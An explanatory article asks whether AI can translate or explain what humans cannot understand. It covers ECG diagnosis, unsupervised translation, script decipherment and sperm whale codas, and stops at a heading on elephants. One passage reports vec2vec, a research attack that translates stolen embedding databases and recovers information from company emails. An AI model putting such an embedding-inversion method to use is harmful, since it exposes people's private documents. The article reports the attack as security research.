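# Can AI translate or explain what humans cannot understand?

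## What does it mean to translate or explain something people cannot understand?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems routinely translate between human languages, and researchers have begun to apply the same methods to material that nobody understands, such as whale calls. In medicine and mathematics, AI systems also produce results that pass the available checks but that nobody can explain. Even the engineers who build these systems cannot say in detail how they reach an answer. Whether a machine can put such things into terms people understand is a question for linguists and philosophers as much as for computer scientists. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to understand what AI models compute and why, also work on this question.

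The idea of translating something humans cannot understand looks self-defeating when stated in general terms. If people understand the content once a machine has translated it, then they were capable of understanding it all along. If they still do not understand it, the machine does not seem to have translated it, since its output means nothing to them.

Translation and explanation are different tasks, and confusing them is part of the difficulty. To translate is to restate content in another language or code while keeping its meaning. A good English version of a German textbook on quantum mechanics does this, but a reader who lacks the mathematics will still get very little from it, so a reader's confusion doesn't prove that a translation is bad. That reader wants an explanation, which is an answer to a "why" or "how" question that lets its recipient understand the thing explained. *A Mathematical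 Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a good explanation as one that shows someone why they should have expected an event that their best theory had not led them to expect. The harder case is content that nobody understands, because then nobody can compare the meaning of the original with that of the translation.

### Four senses of "cannot understand"

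The rest of the contradiction depends on reading "cannot" as "never, by any means", but people use the word far more loosely. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) complain that philosophers who believe in fixed limits to the human mind conflate several limitations. Their distinctions help separate four senses of "cannot".

Sometimes people cannot understand something until others have developed the concepts it requires. Human biology has changed little in the past 40,000 years, but for nearly all of that time nobody could have followed a lecture on curved space-time. Physicists now work with it daily, now that mathematicians have developed the necessary geometry. Earlier people could have understood the theory only in the limited sense that they had the brains for it, so a machine that helped people develop such concepts sooner would help a great deal.

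People cannot understand some things without help from tools or other people. No scientist can model the planet's climate in her head, as Boudry and his co-authors point out, but scientists can model it with equations and computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the physicists involved understand it between them. Whether that counts as understanding is open to dispute. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, accept that a group can understand what no member fully grasps, but only if people in the group grasp the parts and the group can check and contest the result. Without that condition, a community could count as understanding a finding that none of its members grasps even in part.

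People can also understand much of something that they cannot understand in full. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) presents a mathematical proof that four conditions cannot all hold together: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret the explanation of its behaviour, and the explanation is completely faithful, meaning that it matches what the system does in every respect. Interpretability is difficult to define mathematically, so the proof uses length instead. Given the other three conditions, no short explanation exists, and the paper concludes that no interpretable one does either. That last step is weaker than the rest, since people do master long explanations by taking them a chapter at a time. The paper recommends giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of the behaviour that matter for the use at hand, which gives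 people a usable simplification.

Finally, there may be things that people cannot understand in principle, whatever time, teaching or tools they have. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. The original contradiction has force only in this case, and even here it does not rule out every kind of help. A machine could not make people understand such a thing, but it could still give them a correct output, a reason to trust that output, and perhaps a simplification good enough to act on.

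The last sense is difficult to tell from the others because people are bewildered in all of them. For example, mathematicians can derive how many faces, edges and vertices a tesseract (the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube) has and work out its symmetries, yet it is doubtful that any of them can picture one. Boudry and colleagues say that mathematicians have representational access to the tesseract (an accurate theory of it) but may lack imaginative access (an intuitive feel for it). They also suspect that if science ever reached a real limit, progress would not stop abruptly but become gradually harder, with each step taking more effort than the last. If they are right, a limit in principle might feel the same to researchers as content that is beyond comprehension only in practice, because it is too long, complex or unfamiliar for the time and tools they have.

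### Five kinds of content

The reasons people cannot understand something vary with the material. The most familiar kind is an undeciphered human script, such as Linear A, from Bronze Age Crete. Its scribes were people who, judging by the numerals and signs for goods, mostly kept accounts, so anyone who deciphered the script could understand what they wrote. Animal calls, by contrast, may have no meaning to translate, or a meaning with no counterpart in human life. Sperm whales, for example, exchange short rhythmic patterns of clicks, and it is an open question whether a given pattern has content that a sentence could restate.

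A very long proof is hard to understand because of its length, even though each line is clear. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, a computer checked more cases than any human could go through.

The activations of an AI model are stranger. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one point while it processes an input. Engineers train the network by running a procedure that adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers, so they do not choose the weights themselves. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every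 token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A chatbot runs such a model repeatedly, adding one token each time.

Activations are an unusual kind of foreign text because a researcher can read every number exactly, repeat the same run as often as she likes, and change a single value to see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare her to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body. The biologist would still have to work out what the animal was doing, and the researcher still has to find out which patterns in the numbers stand for something. Some patterns may stand for alien concepts, which nobody could put into human terms.

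The last kind is a truth that humans may lack the concepts to understand. Clear examples are hard to find because anyone who could state one would have the concepts. People who believe such truths exist argue that dogs will never understand prime numbers, and they see no reason why humans should be the only animal without a similar limit. The philosopher Colin McGinn's proposed example is how a brain gives rise to consciousness.

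The kind of help people need depends on these differences. Readers of Linear A need a way to decipher the script, while readers of the four-colour proof can already read it but need a shorter argument. For activations, researchers first have to establish what there is to translate.

### A correct diagnosis without an explanation

Translation and explanation are closely related to prediction and verification. Predicting means saying how a case that nobody has examined yet will turn out. Verifying a claim means checking that it is correct, using a method the relevant community accepts. A person can have any one of the four without the others, as a recent diagnostic tool shows.

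Structural heart disease covers faults in the valves, walls and chambers of the heart. Doctors diagnose it mainly with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound that some patients cannot easily get. The electrocardiogram, or ECG, which records the heart's electrical signals, is cheap and routine, but doctors cannot reliably see structural disease in it. EchoNext is a neural network designed to detect the disease from the ECG alone. Its developers trained it on more than a million ECGs paired with echocardiograms, from more than 230,000 patients, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. In their own tests, it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it 85.2% of the time. TechTarget reports that EchoNext scored 77% and cardiologists 64% on the same set of ECGs.

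When an AI model gives a patient's ECG a high score, the doctor has a prediction of what an ultrasound would show, and she can order one to check. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports that in a small pilot study, 73% of the patients whom the model rated as high-risk had structural heart disease that nobody had recognised. If the software prints "high risk of structural heart disease" instead of a number, she has a translation of the output. But neither the prediction, the ultrasound nor the translation explains which feature of the ECG indicated the disease, or why a damaged valve would produce that feature. It is just as common for a doctor to have an explanation without a prediction. Once the ultrasound shows a narrowed valve, she can explain the patient's breathlessness very well, even though she predicted nothing from the ECG.

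The lack of an explanation may make a model less useful to doctors. Medical Dialogues reports that doctors' accuracy rose to 69% when they saw EchoNext's score before giving their own verdict, which is better than doctors alone but worse than the model alone. The researchers wrote only that this "warrants further exploration" (quoted in AJMC, 2025). One plausible reading is that doctors who disagree with an unexplained score can't tell whether they or the model missed something, though simple distrust of the model would produce the same numbers. Correct outputs are also not necessarily useful. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of such ECG systems, found that in randomised trials they led to more early detection but no improvement in mortality, and it lists limited explainability among the reasons against widespread use.

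Verifying an answer can do little to explain it. For example, neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists cannot do this better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. The answer is easy to check against the patient's record, and the best networks are rarely wrong. But *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that the features behind the prediction remain hard to identify, even when researchers map the regions of the image that the network weights most heavily.

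Long before AI, doctors were using treatments they could not fully explain. They used general anaesthesia this way for more than a century, and they still use lithium this way. Heidari and Mohseni therefore propose that scientists label findings as "verified" or "understood", where an understood finding is a verified one that people can also explain, defend and contest. They would let doctors use a treatment that is verified but not understood. They also limit what "verified" means. Repeating an experiment shows that a result is robust. Checking a proof by computer shows that a formal statement follows, provided the statement captures what the mathematicians meant and the checking program is sound.

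### Understanding as useful compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that to understand something is to have a small, accurate representation of it and be able to generate the information one needs from that representation. He observes that his logic students, just after cramming for an exam, might be able to recite more facts than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. He doesn't need to memorise it because he can rebuild it from a few rules and some general know-how. A fellow student of his once learned an entire proof by heart, and would have been unable to continue if he had forgotten a single step.

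He borrows a way to measure this from statistics, called minimum description length. To describe a body of data D, one can first state a general hypothesis H about its structure and then describe whatever is left over given that hypothesis. The total cost is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L stands for the length of a description, and the best hypothesis is the one that makes the sum smallest. For a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, the hypothesis is one short sentence and almost nothing is left over. For a million random digits no hypothesis helps, the shortest description is the list itself, and there is nothing to understand.

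Wilkenfeld considers an everyday objection to the idea that understanding involves compression. His six-year-old daughter understands why he came home late when he tells her that a meeting ran long, though she seems to have compressed nothing. He replies that understanding comes in degrees. His wife, who has sat through such meetings, can generate much more from the same sentence, such as what makes them overrun and how he probably felt, so she understands his lateness better.

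A zip file is a harder case for the theory that explanation is compression, because it compresses a document but looks like gibberish in a text editor. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that explanations are only those compressions that help people understand. Wilkenfeld similarly counts only compressions from which a person could rebuild the information. Both replies seem right, but they weaken the theory, because "the kind that people can use" is close to what it set out to define. Compression alone is therefore not enough, and whether it helps someone understand depends on what they already know. EchoNext's weights, for example, are in effect a compression of a million ECGs, but a cardiologist can't read them.

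A memorised explanation can sound identical to one that is understood, so the practical test of understanding is performance on new cases. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines this formally. Its definition uses a scope, which is a set of questions weighted by how common, important or difficult each one is, and a rule that scores each answer from 0 to 1. Someone understands the subject within that scope if they answer well across it. The scope includes natural rephrasings of each question, so a stock answer to one standard wording adds little to the score. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) offers two further tests, designed for machines. A machine has understood a theory if it can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. The first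 test works equally well for a person who has just heard a machine's explanation.

Tests of this kind can mislead when the new cases are too similar to the old ones. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a benchmark of reasoning about arguments by exploiting accidental correlations in the test data, a failing known as shortcut learning. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) concludes that a test suited to people may not suit machines. People also take shortcuts. A cardiologist who studied EchoNext's predictions might learn only that traces from one hospital's machines tend to belong to sicker patients. To check whether she had learned something about hearts, an examiner would have to give her traces from a different hospital, switch the model off, and ask her what should change in each trace after a surgeon repairs the valve.

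## How can a machine translate a signal without a dictionary?

Most machine translation systems learn from paired sentences, such as those in United Nations documents that human translators have put into six languages. Undeciphered scripts and animal calls have no such pairs. In 2017, researchers showed that a program can sometimes learn to translate between two languages from a separate collection of text in each, without any words or sentences marked as matching. This technique, called unsupervised machine translation, relies on people using words in similar patterns across languages.

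### Turning words into points

Linguists have long observed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. "Cat" and "dog" both appear near "vet" and "fur", for example, and "road" mostly does not. A program can use this pattern to give each word an embedding, a list of numbers (often 300) that serve as the word's coordinates in a space. The program processes a large body of text, without any definitions, and adjusts the numbers until words with similar contexts lie close together.

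In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the clouds of points for different languages have similar shapes, even for languages as distant as English and Vietnamese. They used 5,000 known word pairs to calculate how to map one cloud onto another. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that needs no known pairs. It rotates one cloud while a neural network, the discriminator, predicts which language each point came from. Training adjusts the rotation to make those predictions less accurate, which happens when the two clouds overlap. The program then pairs common words that are each other's closest match and uses these pairs as a provisional dictionary to calculate a more precise rotation.

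The researchers tested the program on 1,500 words per language pair, with 200,000 candidate translations for each word. From Spanish to English, its top choice was correct 83.3% of the time, slightly better than the 82.9% the researchers achieved with a 5,000-word dictionary. From English to Chinese, it was correct only 32.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% with a dictionary.

### A toy example with four words

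Suppose English had only the words "cat", "dog", "cart" and "road", and an unknown language had only "rask", "vin", "bemi" and "tolu". The table gives the distance between every pair of words in each language. A small distance means the two words occur in similar contexts.

| Distance | English pair | Pair in the unknown language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, dog | rask, vin |
| 2 | cart, road | bemi, tolu |
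| 3 | dog, cart | vin, bemi |
| 4 | cat, cart | rask, bemi |
| 5 | dog, road | vin, tolu |
| 6 | cat, road | rask, tolu |

There are 24 ways to match the four English words with the four unknown ones, but only one fits all the distances. "Dog" is the only English word in both the pair at distance 1 and the pair at distance 3. In the unknown language, that word is "vin", so "vin" means "dog". It follows that "rask" means "cat" and "bemi" means "cart", which leaves "tolu" for "road".

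Some real systems start in much the same way. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) describes a program called VecMap. It lists each word's similarity to every other word in its language, sorts the list, and pairs words from different languages that have the most similar sorted lists. In the toy example, the sorted distances for "cat" are 1, 4 and 6, and only "rask" has the same list.

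Now suppose that "road" and "tolu" each lie one step closer to the other words in their language. The distances become 1 for cat and dog, 1 for cart and road, 3 for dog and cart, 4 for cat and cart, 4 for dog and road, and 5 for cat and road. The words now form a row (cat, dog, cart, road) with the same spacing from either end. The correct matching still fits perfectly, but so does one that reverses the row and gets all four words wrong, with "rask" translated as "road" and "vin" as "cart".

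More text would not help, because it would only make the estimates of the same distances more precise. A single piece of outside evidence, such as a picture of a dog captioned "vin", would settle the whole translation. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that a similar indeterminacy affects the translation of whole human languages.

### From words to sentences

Replacing each word with its match gives a poor translation because languages order words differently. For example, the French "le chat noir dort" becomes "the cat black sleeps". *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) started from word-by-word translations like this and improved them with two exercises.

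One exercise teaches the system what normal sentences look like. The program deletes about a tenth of the words in a real English sentence, slightly shuffles the rest, and trains the system to restore the original. The other exercise is round-trip translation, or back-translation. The program uses the current system to translate a real French sentence into rough English, then trains the system to recover the French. The English may be full of mistakes, but the target is always a sentence that a French speaker wrote. The system also trains in the other direction, from rough French to real English. As it improves, it produces better rough translations for the next round.

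Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Lample and his colleagues reached 15.1 on a standard English–French test, about as good as a similar system trained on 100,000 translated sentence pairs. A separate system, described in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017), scored 15.56 from French to English. Within a year, *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) reported an English–French score of 28.1.

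A successful round trip does not prove that a translation is right. If a system wrongly translates "rask" as "road" and then translates "road" back as "rask", sentences containing the word still return intact. Lample, Ott and their co-authors call the task "ill-posed" because there are many ways to associate the sentences of one language with those of another. The system can avoid some errors because it has learned what normal sentences look like, and "the road chased the dog" is improbable English. Avoiding the others depends on the initial matching of words.

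### Where the shapes stopped matching

Later researchers found that the clouds of points match less well than the early results suggested. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić took the ten most common English nouns and their German translations, and linked each noun to its nearest neighbours in its own language. The two networks of links had different shapes, even though English and German are closely related. They then ran the program of Conneau and his colleagues on new languages. It found the right word 81.9% of the time from English to Spanish, but only 0.09% of the time from English to Finnish and never from English to Estonian. Using a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words did not help. From Estonian to Finnish, which are closely related, the program was right 29.6% of the time.

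The failures depended partly on the random starting point. In roughly one run in ten, Estonian and Finnish did about as well as Turkish, which normally scored 32.7%. Starting instead from the very small set of words spelled identically in the two languages being translated raised the score from almost zero to 28% for Finnish and 31% for Estonian.

Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019) measured the mismatch directly in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* and found that it grows as languages become more distantly related. Marchisio and her colleagues found that translation quality also falls rapidly when the two collections of text come from different domains, such as United Nations documents in one language and ordinary web pages in the other. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) compared systems on ten translation tasks in *When and Why is Unsupervised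 Neural Machine Translation Useless?* and found that those with just 50,000 sentence pairs always did better than the best unsupervised ones. *IsoVec* (2022) points out that the method fails in exactly the cases where it would be most useful.

Researchers also began to train a single model on text in many languages before teaching it to translate. Marchisio and her colleagues credit this approach with the first good results for Sinhala–English and Nepali–English, two pairs with few existing translations. The approach relies less on two separately built spaces having the same shape, because one model builds a single space for all the languages.

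### Deciphering lost scripts

Lost languages rarely leave enough text to build a reliable cloud of points. Luo, Cao and Barzilay therefore compared spellings instead of contexts in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (2019). They tested their program on Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language closely related to Hebrew, and Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek from around 1450 BC. Because scholars had already deciphered both, the researchers could check the program's answers.

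Their program looks for cognates, which are words in two languages that descend from the same ancestor, like English "father" and German "Vater". It relies on four regularities from historical linguistics: corresponding characters appear in similar positions within words, they keep their order, each word usually has one counterpart, and related languages share many cognates. A neural network predicts how each lost word would be spelled in the known language. A matching procedure then pairs words from the two vocabularies to minimize the total difference in spelling. The program retrains the network on these pairs and repeats the cycle.

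| Script and known language | Every word has a cognate | Many words have none |
|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic, with Hebrew | 93.5% correct | 65.9% correct |
| Linear B, with Greek | 84.7% correct | 67.3% correct |

The right-hand column is closer to a real decipherment, in which nobody would know in advance which words had cognates. For Linear B, the researchers gave the program only 455 Greek proper names, and about half of the Linear B words had no counterpart among them. They chose names because scholars had deciphered many of the signs by comparing them with Greek place names.

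These figures count correctly matched words, so they do not show that the program could translate a tablet. They also depend heavily on what the researchers built into the program. When they removed the rule that characters keep their order, accuracy on Ugaritic fell from 65.9% to zero. When they removed only the matching procedure, it fell to 8.6%. More importantly, somebody had to choose Hebrew and Greek as the languages to match against. Linear A has no agreed relative, so there is no obvious second vocabulary to give the program.

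### Translating between AI models

An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Different AI models use codes as incompatible as unrelated languages, so they give the same passage completely different numbers. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who has stolen a database of these lists but has neither the documents nor the model that produced them. They built a program called vec2vec to translate the lists into the code of a model that the attacker does have.

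The program converts both codes into a shared intermediate space and back out. As with word translation, a discriminator pushes the program to make translated lists look like real ones. The program must also return each list nearly unchanged after a round trip and preserve the similarities between passages. The researchers gave it a million passages for each model, with no passage in common. When it then translated new lists, the closest of 8,192 candidates came from the same passage in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

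Three of the models were variants of the same earlier network, BERT, and pairs of these were easy, since even the untranslated lists gave the right match at least 99% of the time. The other pairs are a much better test, because the untranslated lists almost never gave the right match. On those pairs, vec2vec still scored at least 82%. The researchers then fed translated lists for 50 company emails into a program that reconstructs text. For some pairs of models, the output revealed information from as many as 80% of the emails, according to an AI judge.

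The researchers had trained vec2vec on Wikipedia passages, and it did worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, its accuracy for the harder pairs ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to and from CLIP, a model that learned partly from images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. It also required a lot of data. With 10,000 passages from one of the models instead of a million, accuracy on one pair fell from 92% to 1%.

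An attacker who uses vec2vec learns something about the emails only because someone has already built a tool that turns the second model's code into English. All the models in the study also share one type of design, the transformer, and encode text that people wrote. Successful translation between them is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a code for something people have never described.

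### Why a richer language can be easier to translate

Sperm whale codas (their patterns of clicks) have no known related language to compare them with, and whales do not discuss the subjects covered in Wikipedia. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked whether translation could still work. To define a correct translation, they imagined a mermaid fluent in both English and whale communication, and counted an error whenever a program's translation differed from hers. If the whales discussed something English has no words for, she might have to answer "(something about echolocation)".

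The theory assumes that researchers can write the signal down as text, that different messages have different translations, and that the mermaid's method is among those the program can consider. The two languages need not share grammar or subject matter. The theory also requires a prior, which is a way to score how plausible any English sentence is as a translation. A language model could supply one. The program tries different translators and chooses the one whose output is most plausible overall.

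They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". A reader who knows only that sharks eat salmon and other sharks, and that salmon eat herring, can work out most of the words. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, which fits sharks, the only one of the three animals that eats its own kind. "Eog" must then be salmon, which leaves "bennog" for herring.

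The researchers turn this into a mathematical model in which a language is a network of concepts and each sentence states a relation between two of them. With at least 99% probability, the share of sentences that the program gets wrong is at most a constant multiple of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m).

Here n is the number of concepts in English, r is the number in the unknown language, and m is the number of sentences collected. d is the average number of relations per concept, and α is the agreement between the two networks, which is 1 if they have all the same relations and close to 0 if they share almost none.

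The part of the formula with the square root shrinks as researchers collect more sentences. The other part does not contain m, so collecting more sentences does not reduce it. It corresponds to ambiguities like the symmetric row of words, where two matchings fit equally well, and it becomes small only if d is much larger than 1/α². If α is 0.5, each concept needs many more than 4 relations, and if α is 0.1, it needs many more than 100. A complex language is therefore easier to translate in this model, because each concept has more relations that can distinguish it from the others.

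Goldwasser and her colleagues prove a similar result for languages with no internal structure at all. It relies on "common nonsense", meaning texts like "I died 3 times tomorrow" that are implausible in either language. A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a real message into nonsense, and the program can then rule it out. In this model the error is at most a constant multiple of

ln|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)),

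where |Θ| is the number of possible translators, |T| is the number of different messages in the language, and α is now the fraction of texts that are nonsense. If animals have only a few dozen messages, min(m, |T|) can never exceed a few dozen, and recording them for another decade will not reduce the bound.

The theory gives a reason to try, but it does not come close to guaranteeing success. The researchers tested it only on small artificial languages, and they say that their models do not accurately capture natural language. The networks in their proof are random, so concepts rarely have interchangeable roles, whereas real vocabularies contain many words with nearly the same role, such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The proof also assumes that the program finds the best translator, which may take an impractical amount of computation. The weakest point is perhaps the prior, because a language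 model trained only on human text may rate the correct translation of a whale as less plausible than a wrong one that sounds more human.

### Do AI models converge on one picture of the world?

The success of vec2vec would be less surprising if all capable models were learning the same thing. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they are. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, is that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even if one learns from images and another from text. The proposed reason is that images and text both reflect the same underlying reality. If the hypothesis is true and human brains share the representation, a machine's concepts should be fairly easy to put into human terms.

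Many researchers have found such similarities. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes "overwhelming" evidence that models converge with each other, and even with the human brain, but acknowledges no consensus on what they are converging to.

Much of the dispute is about how to measure similarity. One way is to check whether two models agree on which inputs are most similar to a given input, such as which pictures are most like a picture of a horse. Another is to compare the whole pattern of similarities across all inputs, as a score called CKA does. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged the hypothesis by correcting both kinds of score for the similarity expected by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the trend towards greater overall similarity in larger models largely disappeared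 after the correction. The trend towards agreement on which inputs are most similar remained, though the models did not agree on how similar those inputs were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may itself have removed the trend in overall similarity. It adjusts the highest score among many pairs of layers, and they show that this step can hide a real increase. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

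High similarity scores can also have mundane causes. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random weights were more similar to each other (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the similarity therefore comes from the models' shared design. In the trained models, the similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input, and it was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even real convergence would not prove that the models had found the one true description of the world. They may have converged on the statistics of their training data.

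That more modest reading seems to me the best supported so far. It fits the vec2vec results, which were strong between models of ordinary text and much weaker for images or medical jargon.

### The common ground each translation needed

Each of these successes replaced the dictionary with an assumption about what the two sides share. Unsupervised translation between human languages needed speakers who discuss similar things in similar ways and, in practice, fairly similar languages. The decipherment program needed a known relative of the lost language and regular changes in spelling. Vec2vec needed two models that encode the same kind of text for the same purpose. The theory of Goldwasser and her colleagues assumes the least, requiring only enough shared facts about the world to separate plausible translations from implausible ones, but nobody has yet used it to translate a real unknown language.

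The researchers in each experiment could also check their results against known answers. They knew that English–Spanish had worked and English–Finnish had failed because they had dictionaries for both, and they could score the Linear B program because scholars had already deciphered the script. Conneau and his colleagues also estimated accuracy without a dictionary by measuring how closely the two clouds of points fit after the rotation. That estimate tracked the true accuracy well for the human languages they tried, but it would give the backwards reading of the symmetric row a perfect score. Anyone translating a signal that nobody understands will need another check, such as whether the animals respond to a call as the translation predicts.

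## Has AI translated any animal's communication?

As of late 2026, AI has not translated any animal's communication. AI programs can sort animal calls into types, find patterns in how the types combine, and sometimes predict which animal a call is for or how others will react. But no published result shows a program correctly identifying the meaning of a call that nobody already understood.

News reports often treat these achievements as the same. Suppose a researcher records a dog. A program that distinguishes growls from barks has classified the calls. If it detects that two barks usually follow a growl, it has found structure. If it can tell from a growl that the dog is about to bite, it has predicted behaviour. It still hasn't identified what the growl means, because a growl meaning "keep away from my food" and one meaning "I'm frightened" could both come before a bite.

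AI programs are best at classifying animal sounds. *Dolph2Vec* (2026) describes a model trained on more than five years of recordings from a pod of five dolphins, and reports the best results so far at detecting and classifying their whistles. The paper acknowledges that the model learned from sound alone, without the behaviour and surroundings that people would need to interpret a whistle. Researchers can also find structure in calls without knowing what the calls mean. Selbmann, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Call combination patterns in Icelandic killer whales (Orcinus orca)*, found that killer whales produce certain calls one after another more often than chance would predict, but this doesn't explain why they do it.

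### How sperm whales build their codas

The most ambitious work concerns sperm whales, which exchange sequences of clicks called codas when they socialise and between deep dives. A coda has 3 to 40 clicks and usually lasts less than two seconds. Researchers have traditionally sorted codas by the number and spacing of their clicks, which gives about 150 types worldwide and 21 in the Caribbean. Different clans use different types, so a coda can indicate a whale's clan, much as an accent can indicate where a person grew up.

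*Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (Sharma, Gero and colleagues, 2024) analysed 8,719 codas from one Caribbean clan of about 400 whales. Field researchers recorded at least 60 of these whales off Dominica between 2005 and 2018. For 3,948 of the codas, suction-cup tags also captured the order of the calls and which whale made each one. The researchers propose that whales build codas from four features, which they named after musical terms.

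| Feature | What varies | What the recordings show |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | The relative spacing of the clicks | 18 types |
| Tempo | The total length of the coda | Lengths cluster around 5 values |
| Rubato | Slight stretching or shrinking from one coda to the next | A whale's consecutive codas differ by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 for random codas of the same type |
| Ornamentation | An extra click at the end | Present in 4% of codas |

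Five evenly spaced clicks, for example, have the same rhythm whether the whale produces them quickly or slowly. The whales also seem to notice the subtler features. When two whales overlap, they match the lengths of their codas more closely than the coda types alone would explain. After one whale adds an extra click, the odds that the other will join in, pause or stop are about one and a half times as high as after an ordinary coda. The extra click therefore modestly predicts behaviour, but only whether the other whale calls more or less.

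Sharma and her colleagues counted at least 143 combinations that whales use frequently, compared with the 21 types in earlier work. They also estimated how much information a coda could carry, measured in bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). With 18 rhythms, 5 tempos, an optional extra click and 3 kinds of rubato (lengthening, shortening or steady), there are

18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540

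possible codas. Picking out one of 540 takes about 9 bits, whereas picking out one of 21 takes fewer than 5.

These figures are upper limits, and the real amounts are probably much lower. According to *Listening to the Deep* (Maier, 2026), the two most common of about 22 coda types make up roughly two-thirds of all recordings. A coda's type would then carry only about 3 bits, even if whales used all the other types equally often. The claim that the features combine freely is also stronger than the evidence for it. The paper reports that each rhythm occurs with at least one tempo, which would be true even if every rhythm had only one.

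Even a large capacity to carry information would not show that whales use it to say things. Handwriting can vary in size, slant, pressure and spacing in thousands of combinations, but a shopping list means the same in all of them. Sharma and her colleagues say they studied the structure of codas, not their meaning, and they did not play any codas to whales.

### Vowels with no known meaning

Later research looked at the sound of the clicks as well as their timing, and AI provided the first clue. Gašper Beguš, Andrej Leban and Shane Gero trained a neural network to produce imitation codas. They set the network's internal settings to extreme values and measured what changed in the output. The number and timing of clicks changed, as they expected, but so did the mix of frequencies within the clicks, which most researchers had ignored. This suggested that whales might be varying the frequencies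 deliberately.

In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) followed up the clue with methods that phoneticians use on speech. When people talk, the shape of the mouth and throat strengthens certain frequencies, called formants, and these make "ah" sound different from "ee". The researchers found two patterns in 1,214 codas from tagged whales, which they call a-codas and i-codas. Below 10,000 hertz, a-codas have one formant, at about 5,780 hertz, and i-codas have two, at about 3,757 and 6,579 hertz. The clicks within a coda are nearly always of the same kind, which suggests that the whales control the difference. But the pattern may not extend to every whale, because the researchers left out three animals with few recorded codas and no i-codas.

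*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that these sounds also behave like vowels. The a-codas are generally longer, while i-codas come in a short and a long version. When a click at the edge of a coda does not match the rest, it often matches the neighbouring coda instead. People do something similar when they say "ten pounds" quickly and the "n" comes out as an "m".

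The word "vowel" can suggest more than the researchers found. Changing the vowel in "bat" to get "bit" makes a different word, which is how linguists know that the two vowels matter in English. Nobody has found two codas that differ in both vowel and meaning. According to the 2025 paper, no coda has been shown to refer to anything, and the vowels might have no meaningful function.

Independent checks of the structure are at an early stage. *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026) tested whether a program predicts the acoustic category of a whole coda better from the timing and sounds of its clicks than from timing alone. The program was right 14% of the time using timing alone, 10% using click sounds alone and 26% using both. However, the recordings came from only four sources, too few for the significance test to reach the usual 5% threshold. The test calculates how often chance would produce gains this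 large if each source were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, and four sources allow only 16 possible patterns of gains and losses.

*Music of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) compared 1,952 codas with violin playing, drum grooves and sung melodies. It found that a program predicts the next coda better from the previous two than from the previous one alone. Music is a useful comparison because a drum groove, for example, has plenty of structure without any meaning to translate.

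### Playing calls back to elephants

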